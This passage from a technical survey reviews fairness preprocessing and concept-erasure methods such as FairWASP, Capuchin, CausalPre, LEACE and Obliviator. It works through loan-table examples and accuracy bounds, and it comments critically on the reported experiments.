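A weight of 0 deletes a record and a weight of 2 duplicates it, so the resulting dataset works with any learning algorithm. The limits keep each group's label rates close to the original overall rates. A variant called FairWASP-PW only requires the groups' label rates to be close to each other, and searches for the common rate that allows the smallest change. It can therefore change the data less, but the optimization problem is no longer convex.

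Kamiran and Calders' weights already minimise the overall distance from the original data, measured by KL divergence, as the four-part formula shows. Xiong and colleagues describe FairWASP as the first reweighting method, to their knowledge, that seeks to minimise this overall distance, but its novelty is that it accounts for similarity between people. When it has to delete a record, it tends to duplicate one with similar features.

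This can have odd results when group membership is one of the features in the distance, as it is in FairWASP. In the loan example, the closest replacement for an approved high scorer in A is an approved high scorer in B. Deleting ten approved high scorers from A and duplicating ten in B produces parity, but leaves 40 people in A and 60 in B. That solution is exactly as close to the original as one that keeps the groups equal in size.

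### Why whole-number weights are enough

Computing a Wasserstein distance between two versions of a dataset with n records involves n² possible moves, or more than 160 million for 12,800 records. FairWASP avoids this by replacing the fairness limits with penalties. Once the penalties are set, all of an original record's weight moves to the row with the smallest distance after adjusting for the penalties. The algorithm then only has to find the best penalties, of which there are at most eight for two groups and two labels.

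The same idea explains why the final weights are whole numbers. Every record starts with a weight of 1, all of which moves to a single destination, so each row's total is a whole number. Xiong and colleagues prove that this solution remains optimal even when fractional weights are allowed, provided that no record has two equally good destinations at the optimum.

They argue that such ties almost never occur, but the optimisation can create them. Suppose there are five applicants in each group, three approved in A and two in B, and changing someone's group has a very high cost. Exact parity with the same group sizes needs 2.5 approvals in each group. Fractional weights allow this, but with whole-number weights the group sizes have to change, which raises the cost. The theorem is therefore less general than it sounds. This should matter little in a large file, because there is always a best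 solution that splits the weight of only a handful of records, no more than the number of fairness constraints.

In tests on synthetic datasets of up to 12,800 records, FairWASP always finished in under five seconds. Two commercial solvers took more than an hour on datasets of more than 10,000 records, even when they could use fractional weights. FairWASP stopped at a looser tolerance, but its solutions were close to the solvers' in both distance and fairness.

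Xiong and colleagues then trained small neural networks on four datasets, with ten random splits of each, and compared FairWASP with reweighting, feature repair, Learned Fair Representations and, on Adult only, Calmon and colleagues' method. In the plots, both versions of FairWASP are among the best combinations of AUC and parity, often with an AUC similar to that of the original data. In some runs, especially on the German credit data, the network gave everyone the same prediction, which achieves perfect parity but is useless, and these runs produced very wide error bars. The results support FairWASP as a competitive option, but they don't establish that a smaller Wasserstein distance caused the better performance.

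### Smaller datasets with the same aim

A coreset is a small, weighted set of records that stands in for a large dataset. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023) builds one by minimising its Wasserstein distance to the original dataset under similar parity limits. Unlike FairWASP, the method creates new records and allows fractional weights.

The method alternates between two steps. First, a version of FairWASP assigns the original records to the current representatives so that the weighted result meets the fairness limits. Then the method moves each representative's features to the average of its assigned records if the cost is squared distance, or to their median if the cost is absolute distance. Each round lowers the Wasserstein distance or leaves it unchanged, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Without the fairness limits, the method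 becomes Lloyd's algorithm, the standard way to group data into clusters around central points.

The researchers compared the fair coreset method with six other ways of summarising data, including random subsampling and two fair clustering methods. The coresets were 5 to 20 percent of the original dataset's size, or 0.5 to 2 percent for the Adult dataset. Neural networks trained on the fair coresets had 53 percent less disparity on average than those trained on the alternatives. The advantage fell to 18 percent when the alternatives also received a fairness correction, which means that much of it came from having a fairness correction rather than from this particular method.

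They also used 16 coreset records as examples in prompts for two older language models, which predicted income for 200 people from the Adult dataset.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo: accuracy | Disparity | GPT-4: accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 0.040 | 76.5% | 0.42 |
| Balanced examples | 58.0% | 0.019 | 74.4% | 0.33 |
| Fair coreset | 55.0% | 0.010 | 65.2% | 0.27 |

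For GPT-4, the coreset lowered accuracy by eleven percentage points, while ordinary balanced examples lowered it by only two and still removed more than half as much disparity as the coreset. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Sixteen records can hardly preserve a whole distribution, and the loss of accuracy makes the coreset hard to recommend for this use.

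### Repairing dependence outside the permitted features

All of these methods aim at parity. Capuchin, by Salimi and colleagues, instead allows a person's group to influence the outcome through permitted features. The analyst sorts the features into permitted and forbidden, but doesn't have to specify all the causal relationships among them. Under the system's goal, called justifiable fairness, changing someone's group while holding the permitted features fixed should not change the distribution of the model's decisions, no matter which other features, if any, are also held fixed.

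Salimi and colleagues prove that a suitable conditional independence in the training data is enough to make a model fair. Their proof covers only "reasonable" models, meaning models that closely reproduce the data's relation between features and label.

Conditional independence is a difficult target because mixing two datasets that satisfy it can produce one that doesn't. For example, if everyone in one file belongs to group A and is approved, and everyone in another belongs to group B and is refused, group and label are independent within each file but perfectly correlated once the files are combined. The problem is therefore not convex, and Salimi and colleagues show that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

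Capuchin offers two approaches. The first uses a logic solver to find the fewest records to insert or delete so that every required combination is present. For instance, if a department's records include an admitted man and a refused woman, they must also include a refused man and an admitted woman. For each combination of permitted features, the second approach replaces the table of counts by group and label with a nearby table whose rows are proportional. On Adult, the logic-solver approach removed almost half of the measured discrimination while reducing accuracy by only 1 percent.

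OTClean, the method of Pirhadi and colleagues, looks for the repair with the lowest transport cost. They prefer this measure to KL divergence because the analyst can specify which changes to a record are small and which are large. The output is a random mapping from old records to new ones, which analysts can also apply to records that arrive later. An exact solution is again impractical for large files, so OTClean adds a term that favors spreading each record's probability over several destinations. This allows a much faster algorithm, but the repair it finds may not have the lowest transport cost.

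### CausalPre's distortion test

*CausalPre* returns to KL divergence. Its target leaves the joint distribution of everything except the label unchanged and replaces only the label's distribution:

$$P'(v,y)=P(v)\,P(y\mid z)$$

Here v contains all the columns except the label, and z contains the permitted columns and any unrelated to the protected attribute. The label then depends only on z. This target is the projection, since its distance from the original equals the conditional mutual information between the label and the forbidden columns, including the protected attribute. Adding a permitted column to z can lower that distance but never raise it, so CausalPre starts with all the permitted columns.

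In a hiring dataset for manual labour, for example, the method would keep the real variation in strength among men and among women, and correct only how hiring depends on gender. The paper warns that methods that enforce only conditional independence can produce a dataset in which all men are strong and all women are weak.

Most datasets have too many combinations of values to calculate this distribution in full. CausalPre therefore divides the columns into small, overlapping sets of strongly related columns and generates a new dataset from them. The label depends only on the most informative permitted columns. Every column gets new values, and the actual distance from the original includes approximation errors.

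The distortion test covered three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and Census-KDD, a larger census file with about 196,000 records. On Adult, CausalPre had a KL divergence more than 70 percent lower than the version of Capuchin that uses the logic solver, and more than 50 percent lower than the count-based version. A variant that mixes 99 percent of the fair distribution with 1 percent of the original had an even lower divergence on all three datasets.

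OTClean ran out of memory on Adult and Census-KDD, but its original version did well on COMPAS, which has about 6,000 records and eight columns. However, that version enforces a different condition, which makes the protected attribute independent of the forbidden features given the permitted ones and does not directly constrain the label. It also alters the test records. Its smaller distortion could therefore reflect an easier condition as well as a better method.

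The comparison with Capuchin also needs caution. Capuchin was designed for conditions that involve every column, so the CausalPre researchers had to adapt it by repairing some columns and then generating the rest. Some of the distortion may come from that adaptation. CausalPre's target minimises KL divergence, whereas OTClean minimises transport cost and Capuchin's logic solver minimises the number of inserted and deleted records.

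With any projection, as with the loan tables, the smallest change by one measure can be a large change by another. On Adult, the version of Capuchin that tries to edit the fewest records had more than three times the KL divergence of CausalPre. An analyst who calls a change minimal should say which distance they used, and preferably report at least one other that the method did not optimise.

The same experiments trained three kinds of classifier on the processed data and tested them on unaltered records. The measure of discrimination compared the groups' odds of a positive prediction among people with the same permitted features. On Census-KDD, CausalPre reduced discrimination by 59 to 77 percent, depending on the classifier, and AUC fell by less than 0.7 percent. On Adult, CausalPre's AUC was on average 1.67 percent higher than that of Capuchin's count-based version, and its fairness was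 similar or better. On COMPAS, CausalPre was fairer than the original version of OTClean but had a lower AUC.

### Choosing the permitted features

Causal methods require someone to decide which differences between groups are legitimate, rather than how equal the groups should be. The data alone can't determine this. In Salimi and colleagues' admissions example, a college considers applicants' hobbies, which may differ by gender and also affect which department people choose, so someone has to decide whether hobbies are a fair basis for admission. Permitting more features generally makes the repair look smaller, so an organisation that wants to report little distortion has a reason to permit too many.

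Treating doubtful features as forbidden can also remove useful information. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, published in March 2026, gives the example of a lender that has applicants' zip codes. A zip code correlates with race, but it can also indicate that the town's only large factory is about to close, which makes default more likely. Forbidding it removes both kinds of information.

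In another example, the dataset is missing the relevant feature. Test scores depend heavily on family wealth, so a university awarding scholarships might forbid their use. But a high score from a poor student may be a sign of resilience, an unrecorded trait that helps predict academic success.

The paper's method, LatentPre, adds a hidden attribute to represent such factors. This attribute influences the label and some of the forbidden features, but is independent of the protected attribute. An algorithm alternates between estimating each person's hidden value and updating the probabilities that connect it to the recorded columns. LatentPre then adjusts the data so that the label can depend on the hidden attribute but not directly on the forbidden features.

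This works only if the recorded data contain enough information to determine how the hidden attribute behaves. The researchers choose the hidden attribute's position among the other attributes, and remove some nearby connections, so that almost any set of probabilities can be recovered from the data. The names of the hidden values are still arbitrary, so the algorithm can separate two types of applicant but does not show which type is "resilient".

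The independence assumption is harder to defend. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, local economic conditions are likely to differ by race. A hidden attribute that is independent of race can't fully represent those conditions, so it can capture only the part of the zip code's predictive value that is unrelated to race. LatentPre lets the analyst use some information from a doubtful feature, but the analyst still has to decide which features are doubtful and whether the hidden attribute is a fair reason for a decision.

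## Removing a concept from learned representations with the least change

The methods described so far mostly edit named columns, such as age or credit score. Developers also need to debias embeddings, the vectors that neural networks compute from text and images. A simple classifier can often predict gender from all the numbers in an embedding together, even though no single number stands for gender. Researchers call removing such information concept erasure, and they usually measure the distortion it causes as the mean squared distance between the old and new vectors.

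### The smallest change that defeats linear classifiers

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that a vector X does not help a linear classifier predict a protected attribute S if and only if every coordinate of X has zero covariance with S, or equivalently, every group has the same mean vector. Because a linear prediction is a weighted sum of the coordinates, its average over a group equals the prediction at the group's mean. Under a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, varying the predictions around that average cannot reduce the expected loss. Therefore, if all groups share one mean, no linear model can beat a constant guess.

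Their method, also called LEACE, reaches this condition with a closed formula:

$$r(x)=x-W^{-1}PW(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of X. The matrix W whitens the data, which means that it makes the coordinates uncorrelated with a variance of 1. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened vector covaries with S. LEACE then undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from x. With two groups there is only one such direction. If c lists the covariances of the coordinates with S, and Σ is the covariance matrix of X, the formula and its cost become

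$$r(x)=x-c\,\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c},\qquad E\|r(X)-X\|^2=\frac{\|c\|^2}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

This map makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that removes the covariance. It remains the best even if some coordinates count more than others, whereas the Wasserstein projections in the previous section depend on the transport costs.

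Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates, X₁ and X₂. X₁ and S are independent coin tosses with values of −1 or 1, and X₂ is their sum, so only X₂ covaries with S. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, for a mean squared change of 1. The more obvious solution, setting X₂ to zero, gives a change of 2. Using X₁ changes the data less because it partly reconstructs X₂, and it contains no information about S.

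### Weak correlations and known labels

Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, each has variance 1, and only the first correlates with S. LEACE sets that coordinate to its mean for everyone. The mean squared change is 1 whether the correlation r is 0.9 or 0.01, because the length of c cancels out of the cost formula. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, for standardised data like these, LEACE is the same as deleting the concept's direction, which is a technique for steering generative models.

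The distortion is zero only if the covariance between the vectors and the attribute is exactly zero, which almost never happens in a sample. LEACE therefore removes one direction even when the attribute is unrelated to the vectors, but with 768 standardised coordinates, one direction is only 0.13 percent of the total variance.

If the analyst knows S for every case, a smaller change is enough. The best one subtracts the linear regression of X on S:

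$$X'=X-\mathrm{Cov}(X,S)\,\mathrm{Var}(S)^{-1}\,(S-E[S])$$

For two groups, this shifts each group's mean to the overall mean and preserves all differences within the group. In the example with standardised coordinates, the distortion is r², so a correlation of 0.1 gives a distortion of 0.01, compared with 1 for LEACE. More generally, the distortion for two groups is LEACE's distortion times the share of the variance in S that a linear regression on X explains. In the coin-toss example, that share is 100 percent because X₂ − X₁ equals S, so knowing the label does not reduce the distortion.

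Belrose and colleagues tested the ordinary version of LEACE on vectors that BERT, an early language model, had produced from biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the new vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap widened again to 0.158, erasing almost two-thirds of the improvement in fairness. LEACE equalises average scores across everyone in a group, whereas this gap compares men and women in the same profession.

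### When the concept and the task are related

Equal group means do not stop a nonlinear classifier from identifying the group. If half of group A has a value of −1 and half has 1, while everyone in group B has 0, both means are zero and LEACE changes nothing, but the square of the value still identifies everyone's group.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information survives in practice. They computed vectors for celebrity photographs with four vision models and tested 85 pairings of a task with an attribute to hide. After LEACE, a linear classifier detected the hidden attribute in new photographs with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

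They also used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88 percent show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without one.

| AUC | Original | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
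| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The linear model loses so much accuracy under LEACE because LEACE makes the overall means equal for patients with and without a tube. Suppose a linear score for a collapsed lung does not depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Patients with a tube have collapsed lungs more often, so their average score is still higher overall, and LEACE does not allow that difference. He and colleagues prove that when task and attribute are associated, the means can't be equal both overall and within each diagnosis unless linear models can no longer predict the diagnosis at all.

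Their alternative equalises the means only within each diagnosis. It reduced the linear model's AUC loss by 76 percent, with about the same leakage among patients who share a diagnosis. Anyone who can predict the diagnosis can still guess who had a tube, so the method suits a hospital that accepts that inference but not someone who wants demographic parity. On the photographs, it helped only when the task and the attribute were strongly associated.

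He and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts the regression on the known attribute, which is the smallest change by squared distance. It made the tube easier to detect. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original vectors. The overall difference between patients with and without a tube is partly due to their diagnoses, so subtracting all of it moves the vectors of two patients with the same diagnosis too far apart if only one has a tube.

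### How much can survive perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) considers a stricter goal, in which the new vector X′ must be independent of S, so that no classifier of any kind can detect the group. It measures what survives by the mutual information between X′ and X. Since the eraser sees only X, this splits into two parts:

$$I(X';X)=I(X';S)+I(X';X\mid S)$$

Perfect erasure makes the first part zero. The second can't exceed H(X | S), the uncertainty about the vector that remains when the group is known. The bound is therefore

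$$I(X';X)\le H(X\mid S)$$

The unavoidable loss is the mutual information between X and S, which is at most one bit for two groups. An eraser loses no more than this if X′ and S together are enough to recover X.

The paper assumes a finite set of possible vectors, each found in only one group. Its eraser reaches the bound when the groups have the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order. The eraser pairs each vector in one group with an equally likely vector in the other and gives both the same new value. If the lists differ, it assigns new values at random, using a coupling that leaves as little uncertainty as possible. Finding the best coupling is NP-hard, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of it.

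When the groups' lists of probabilities differ, the bound is unreachable only if the eraser always maps a given vector to the same new value. The paper treats it as unreachable whenever the lists differ. Suppose one group's two vectors have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the other's have 0.5 and 0.5. A random eraser can use three new values, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in both groups. The new value and the group together still determine the original vector, so this eraser reaches the bound.

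Retaining the maximum amount of information doesn't guarantee a useful result. Suppose each vector encodes a loan applicant's group and score. The paper's eraser would merge group A's 30 high scorers, all approved, with group B's 30 low scorers, all refused, because the two types are equally common. It would also merge A's 20 low scorers with B's 20 high scorers. The result retains the maximum of 0.97 bits, but predicting approval from it is no better than tossing a coin.

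A random eraser can retain as much information with three new values. The first covers 20 high scorers from each group, the second covers 20 low scorers from each, and the third covers the remaining ten high scorers from A and ten low scorers from B. A model can then predict 90 of the 100 decisions correctly. This loss of ten percentage points is the minimum that Kamiran and Calders' formula gives for parity. Mutual information measures how many distinctions survive, whether or not they are needed.

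In the paper's simulations with three-dimensional vectors, its eraser reached the bound when the groups' probabilities matched. When they didn't match, the eraser still leaked nothing about the group, but it retained less information. LEACE retained much of the information but leaked a lot about the group.

The researchers then removed gender from word embeddings and religion from 3,072-dimensional embeddings of online comments. Their eraser leaked less information about the removed concept than the other methods did, and it retained about as much of the original embeddings as earlier nonlinear methods. Because mutual information is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, they measured retention on these datasets by how accurately a neural network could reconstruct the original vectors. The experiments therefore confirm the bound only in simulation.

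### Methods for nonlinear erasure

Earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure used less direct objectives. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, start from an estimate of how many bits it takes to record n vectors of d coordinates to within an error ε:

$$R(V)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}VV^{\top}\Big)$$

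V is the matrix whose rows are the vectors. The "distortion" in the title is this recording error, not the change to the data. KRaM trains a neural network to spread out the vectors within each group while keeping R for the whole dataset near its original value. Without that restriction, the groups can expand and remain separable. Shrinking the whole space would hide the groups, but it would also make everyone's vectors alike.

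Spreading out each group does not ensure that the groups overlap completely. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared several methods, including KRaM, on biographies and social media posts. Even the best earlier method left a nonlinear classifier 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and setup. Their method, Obliviator, brought the classifier close to chance. Obliviator gradually reduces a kernel measure of dependence between the vectors and the attribute, which is zero only when the two are independent, while trying to preserve dependence on the original vectors and, if available, the task labels.

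The amount of useful information lost varied with the language model that produced the vectors. Removing gender from the biographies left more information about profession in vectors from a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than in BERT's. When profession labels guided the erasure, the DeepSeek vectors lost only a little accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff may reflect how a particular model mixes gender with profession, rather than an unavoidable link between them. The tradeoff also worsened when they fitted the eraser to a sample in which race and sentiment were more strongly related.

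In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce X′ and a decoder to reconstruct X from X′ and S. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for dependence between X′ and S. If reconstruction is perfect and X′ is independent of S, the encoder reaches the same bound of H(X | S). The proof assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of S, which is unlikely for gender and profession. On the BERT biographies, the method retained more accuracy than Obliviator at comparable levels of leakage, even though only Obliviator could use profession labels.

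### What squared distance misses

LEACE's small squared change matters most when the network that uses the vectors stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which removes the same information but generally moves the vectors further. These are the prediction losses for three of the models, in bits per byte:

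| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Orthogonal projection | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

LEACE did less damage than the orthogonal projection in every model. Removing an equal number of random directions did almost no damage, so the damage depends on what is removed as well as how much. LEACE also made the vectors at some layers so long that the calculation failed, which never happened with the orthogonal projection. The researchers solved this by blending the two methods whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance.

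The difference in squared distance may not matter for a linear model retrained on the new vectors. In the coin-toss example, one eraser turns (X₁, X₂) into (X₁, 0) and the other into (X₁, X₁). The first moves the data twice as far, but a linear model can make the same predictions from either. He and colleagues note that this holds for any two projections that remove the same directions, provided the model is retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They also tested an eraser designed to preserve the vectors' covariance with the diagnosis. Retrained linear models did about as well with it as with LEACE, differing by at most 0.009.

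Small squared changes can also destroy important information. If a coordinate with a variance of 0.01 is the only sign of a disease, deleting it produces an average squared change of just 0.01, but no model can then detect the disease. Conversely, rotating all the vectors can move them far without removing any information, since a retrained network can undo the rotation. Simai and colleagues similarly note that a small reconstruction error in their own method does not by itself show that the non-sensitive information has survived.

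Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues propose checking how many of each vector's nearest neighbours remain its neighbours after erasure. A rotation leaves this score at its maximum, as it should. But losing the low-variance disease coordinate would hardly lower the score, because that coordinate has little effect on which vectors are close together.

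## What a distance implies for models trained on the changed data

Total variation and Wasserstein distance each put an upper bound on how much accuracy a model trained on debiased data can lose on real cases, but the actual loss is often far smaller.

### A limit from total variation

A classifier's error rate is the probability that its prediction differs from the label. Since total variation is the largest difference in any event's probability, it also limits how far apart the classifier's error rates on two datasets can be. If R_P(f) is the error rate of classifier f on the original data and R_Q(f) is its error rate on the changed data, then

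$$|R_P(f)-R_Q(f)|\le TV(P,Q)$$

The total variation only has to cover the label and the features that the classifier uses.

Let f_P be the best classifier for the original data and f_Q the best one for the changed data. Then

$$R_P(f_Q)\le R_Q(f_Q)+TV\le R_Q(f_P)+TV\le R_P(f_P)+2\,TV$$

The first and last steps use the inequality above, and the middle one holds because no classifier has a lower error rate than f_Q on the changed data. Training on the changed data therefore raises the error rate on the original data by at most twice the total variation. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives this proof for settings where people adapt their behaviour to the classifier's decision rule. The argument also works within a restricted class, such as linear models, but it leaves out the error from training on a finite sample.

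The factor of two is necessary. Suppose the lender in the loan example relabels 26 of group A's 30 approved high scorers as refused. The total variation is 0.26, and most high scorers in the file are now refused, so a model that uses only the score will refuse everyone. It will be wrong for 50 percent of the original applicants, close to the limit of 52 percent.

A KL divergence of D also limits how much the error rate can rise. Since D is at least twice the square of the total variation, the rise is at most √(2D). In Calmon and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, D was 0.021 nats, so the limit is about 20 percentage points. In their Adult experiment, the total variation was 0.007, so the limit is 1.4 points.

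Both limits apply only when new cases arrive in the original format. Calmon and colleagues also transformed new cases, so neither limit applies to the classifiers they tested. Those classifiers had to predict real outcomes from changed features, a combination found in neither the original nor the changed data.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study models trained on one distribution and used on another. They consider total variation too strict because it covers every possible event, including ones that no model of the chosen type could produce. Their alternative is

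$$R_P(f)\le R_Q(f)+D_H+\lambda$$

Here D_H is the largest difference between the two datasets in how often two models of the chosen type disagree. The other term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single model of that type can have on the two datasets. Analysts can roughly estimate D_H without labels by training a classifier to tell original records from changed ones. This estimate is most useful when a method changes the features. Relabelling leaves the features unchanged, so D_H is zero and the whole effect of relabelling is in λ, which is harder to estimate because it depends on the labels.

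### What the lender's models learn

The loan table is simple enough that we can compare these limits with what actually happens. Suppose the lender trains a model whose only input is the score, and the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above one half.

| Training data | New applicants' scores | Error on original labels | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | 0% | 0.67 |
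| Labels flipped | Unchanged | 0% | 0.67 |
| Reweighted | Unchanged | 0% | 0.67 |
| Scores moved | Unchanged | 0% | 0.67 |
| Scores moved | Moved | 10% | 1 |

In the first four rows, the model learns the lender's old rule, because every file still has most high scorers approved and most low scorers refused. The model loses no accuracy and does not improve parity, although each altered file has a total variation distance of 0.10 from the original, which would allow a loss of 20 percentage points. Leaving out the group brings the distance to zero only for the reweighted file, and a distance of zero correctly rules out any loss there.

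If the lender also shifts new applicants' scores, the model approves 25 people in each group. It refuses five members of A whom the lender originally approved, and approves five members of B whom the lender refused. The same training file can therefore lead to no loss of accuracy and no parity, or to a ten-point loss and full parity, so its distortion doesn't measure the accuracy lost or the fairness gained.

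How the lender turns predictions into decisions also matters. Suppose a model trained on the relabelled file sees both group and score, and the lender approves each person at random with the predicted probability. High scorers in A then get a loan five times out of six and low scorers in B one time in six, and on average half of each group is approved. A cutoff at one half discards these differences in probability, because it uses only whether each prediction is above or below one half.

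Large distances can be harmless. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, prove that models trained on synthetic data can perform as well as models trained on real data even if the features are distributed differently. The synthetic data must preserve the relation between features and label, and the model must be flexible enough to represent it. If the model is too simple, the distribution of the features matters. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve depends on where most of the data lie.

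Xu and colleagues also show that preserving the ranking of two models requires less similarity between the datasets than preserving their accuracy. A simple version of this result follows from the inequality for error rates. If one model's error rate on the changed data is lower than another's by more than twice the total variation, its error rate is also lower on the original data.

### A limit from transport distance

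Total variation is not very informative about feature repair, because shifting every value slightly can produce a total variation of 1, the maximum. Del Barrio and colleagues use Wasserstein distance instead, and assume that new cases go through the repair too. They compare the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach, before and after full repair.

Let η_s(x) be the probability of a positive label for someone in group s with features x. The theorem assumes that η_s is Lipschitz with constant K, meaning that moving the features by a distance t changes the probability by at most Kt. If repair moves each group's feature distribution μ_s to a common distribution ν, then

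$$R_B(X')-R_B(X,S)\le 2\sqrt2\,K\Big(\sum_s\pi_s W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)\Big)^{1/2}$$

The proof applies the best original rule to the repaired features. A decision changes only if the repair moves η, that person's probability of a positive label, across one half. Reversing a decision adds an expected error of |2η − 1|. This is twice the distance from η to one half, so it is at most twice the change in η. The Lipschitz condition therefore limits the added error to 2K times the distance moved. The average distance can't exceed the root mean square distance, which gives the bound with a constant of 2K. The extra √2 in the theorem comes from a less direct way of adding up the two groups and isn't needed.

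At the barycenter, the common distribution used in joint repair, group A moves π_B times the distance between the groups and group B moves π_A times that distance. The weighted sum of squares is therefore

$$\pi_A\pi_B^2W_2^2+\pi_B\pi_A^2W_2^2=\pi_A\pi_B W_2^2(\mu_A,\mu_B)$$

and the limit becomes

$$2\sqrt2\,K\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}\;W_2(\mu_A,\mu_B)$$

The last line of the 2018 derivation has √2 K π_A π_B W₂² instead, omitting the square root and a factor of two. This must be a misprint, because the result as printed would depend on the units of the features. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) restores the square root but still omits the factor of two.

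A more serious problem is that the rule used in the proof depends on the group, which normally isn't an input to a model trained on repaired features. Suppose two equally large groups already have identical features, but the lender approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B. Repair moves nobody, so the theorem implies no loss. Yet a model using only the features is wrong half the time, while one that also uses the group makes no errors. The theorem holds if the label depends on the features in the same way in both groups. It also holds if the model can use the group after the repair, but then parity is no longer guaranteed.

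The limit can be very loose even when it holds. In the earlier example of men's and women's test scores, with groups of equal size, full repair moves scores by a root mean square distance of 79 points. If each extra point changes the chance of a positive label by at most 0.1 percentage points, the theorem limits the rise in the error rate to 22 percentage points, or 16 with the sharper constant. If each point can change that chance by 0.5 percentage points, both limits exceed 50 percentage points, and the Bayes risk can never rise by more than 50.

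In the loan table, coding low scores as 0 and high scores as 1 gives K = 1. A tenth of the applicants move by 1, so the root mean square distance is √0.1, or 0.32. This gives a bound of 89 percentage points on the loss of accuracy, while the actual loss is ten. Del Barrio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound only offers guidance on which common distribution to choose. Minimising it leads to the barycenter, but that doesn't prove the barycenter loses the least accuracy.

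### Fair predictions without fair features

Full repair ensures parity for every classifier that uses only the repaired features. The 2020 review points out that all such classifiers satisfy parity if and only if the groups' feature distributions coincide. The data needs to change less if only one prediction matters.

For numerical predictions, the same review gives the exact increase in mean squared error that parity requires when the predictor can use the group and its best predictions have a continuous distribution in each group. The increase depends on the distance between the groups' predictions, not on how different their features are. Suppose two equally large groups have predicted incomes with the same spread but averages $10,000 apart. Parity moves every prediction by $5,000, which raises the mean squared error by the square of that amount. The review gives no equivalent lower bound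 for classification.

*Task-tailored Pre-processing* makes a similar argument using the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation:

$$\rho(X,S)=\sup_{f,g}E[f(X)\,g(S)]$$

The functions f and g must each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation is zero only if X and S are independent, and it can be as high as 1. For two yes-or-no variables it is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, which is 0.20 for score and group in the loan table. For any model u and changed features X′,

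$$\rho(u(X'),S)\le\rho(X',S)$$

because any function of the model's prediction is also a function of the features. For example, a customer file might include shirt size, which helps reveal a person's sex but has no effect on a model's predictions about credit. General repair would change the shirt sizes even if the predictions were already fair.

The inequality proves that fair predictions are a weaker requirement than independent features, so the best way to make predictions fair cannot be worse than the best way to make the features independent. It doesn't show how much accuracy general repair loses unnecessarily. Changing the shirt sizes, for example, distorts the file but doesn't make the credit model less accurate.

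The method that the paper proposes searches for a mapping G that turns the original data into new features X′ and labels Y′:

$$\min_G\;E[\ell(Y',h(X'))]+\lambda\,\rho(h(X'),S)$$

$$\text{where } h \text{ minimises } E[\ell(Y',h(X'))],\quad \Delta_X(X,X')\le\delta_X,\quad \Delta_Y(Y,Y')\le\delta_Y$$

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, λ is the weight on fairness, and δ_X and δ_Y limit the distortion of features and labels. The inner model h trains on the changed data with no fairness penalty and no access to the group, much as an ordinary user's model would. The outer problem adjusts the mapping so that this model is both accurate and fair. Neural networks represent the mapping and the model, and a third network estimates the correlation. In the tabular experiments, the limits apply to the average change in each feature, so they protect individuals less than Calmon and colleagues' limits do.

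### When users choose their own models

The user may train a different model from h. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* gives conditions under which the improvement still carries over. The analyst's class of models must include the user's, and the models and their losses must satisfy Lipschitz conditions, which tree-based models may not. If F is the fall in the correlation between predictions and group, the paper proves that

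$$F_{user}\ge F_{analyst}-g-d(h,h_{user})-\frac{C}{\lambda}$$

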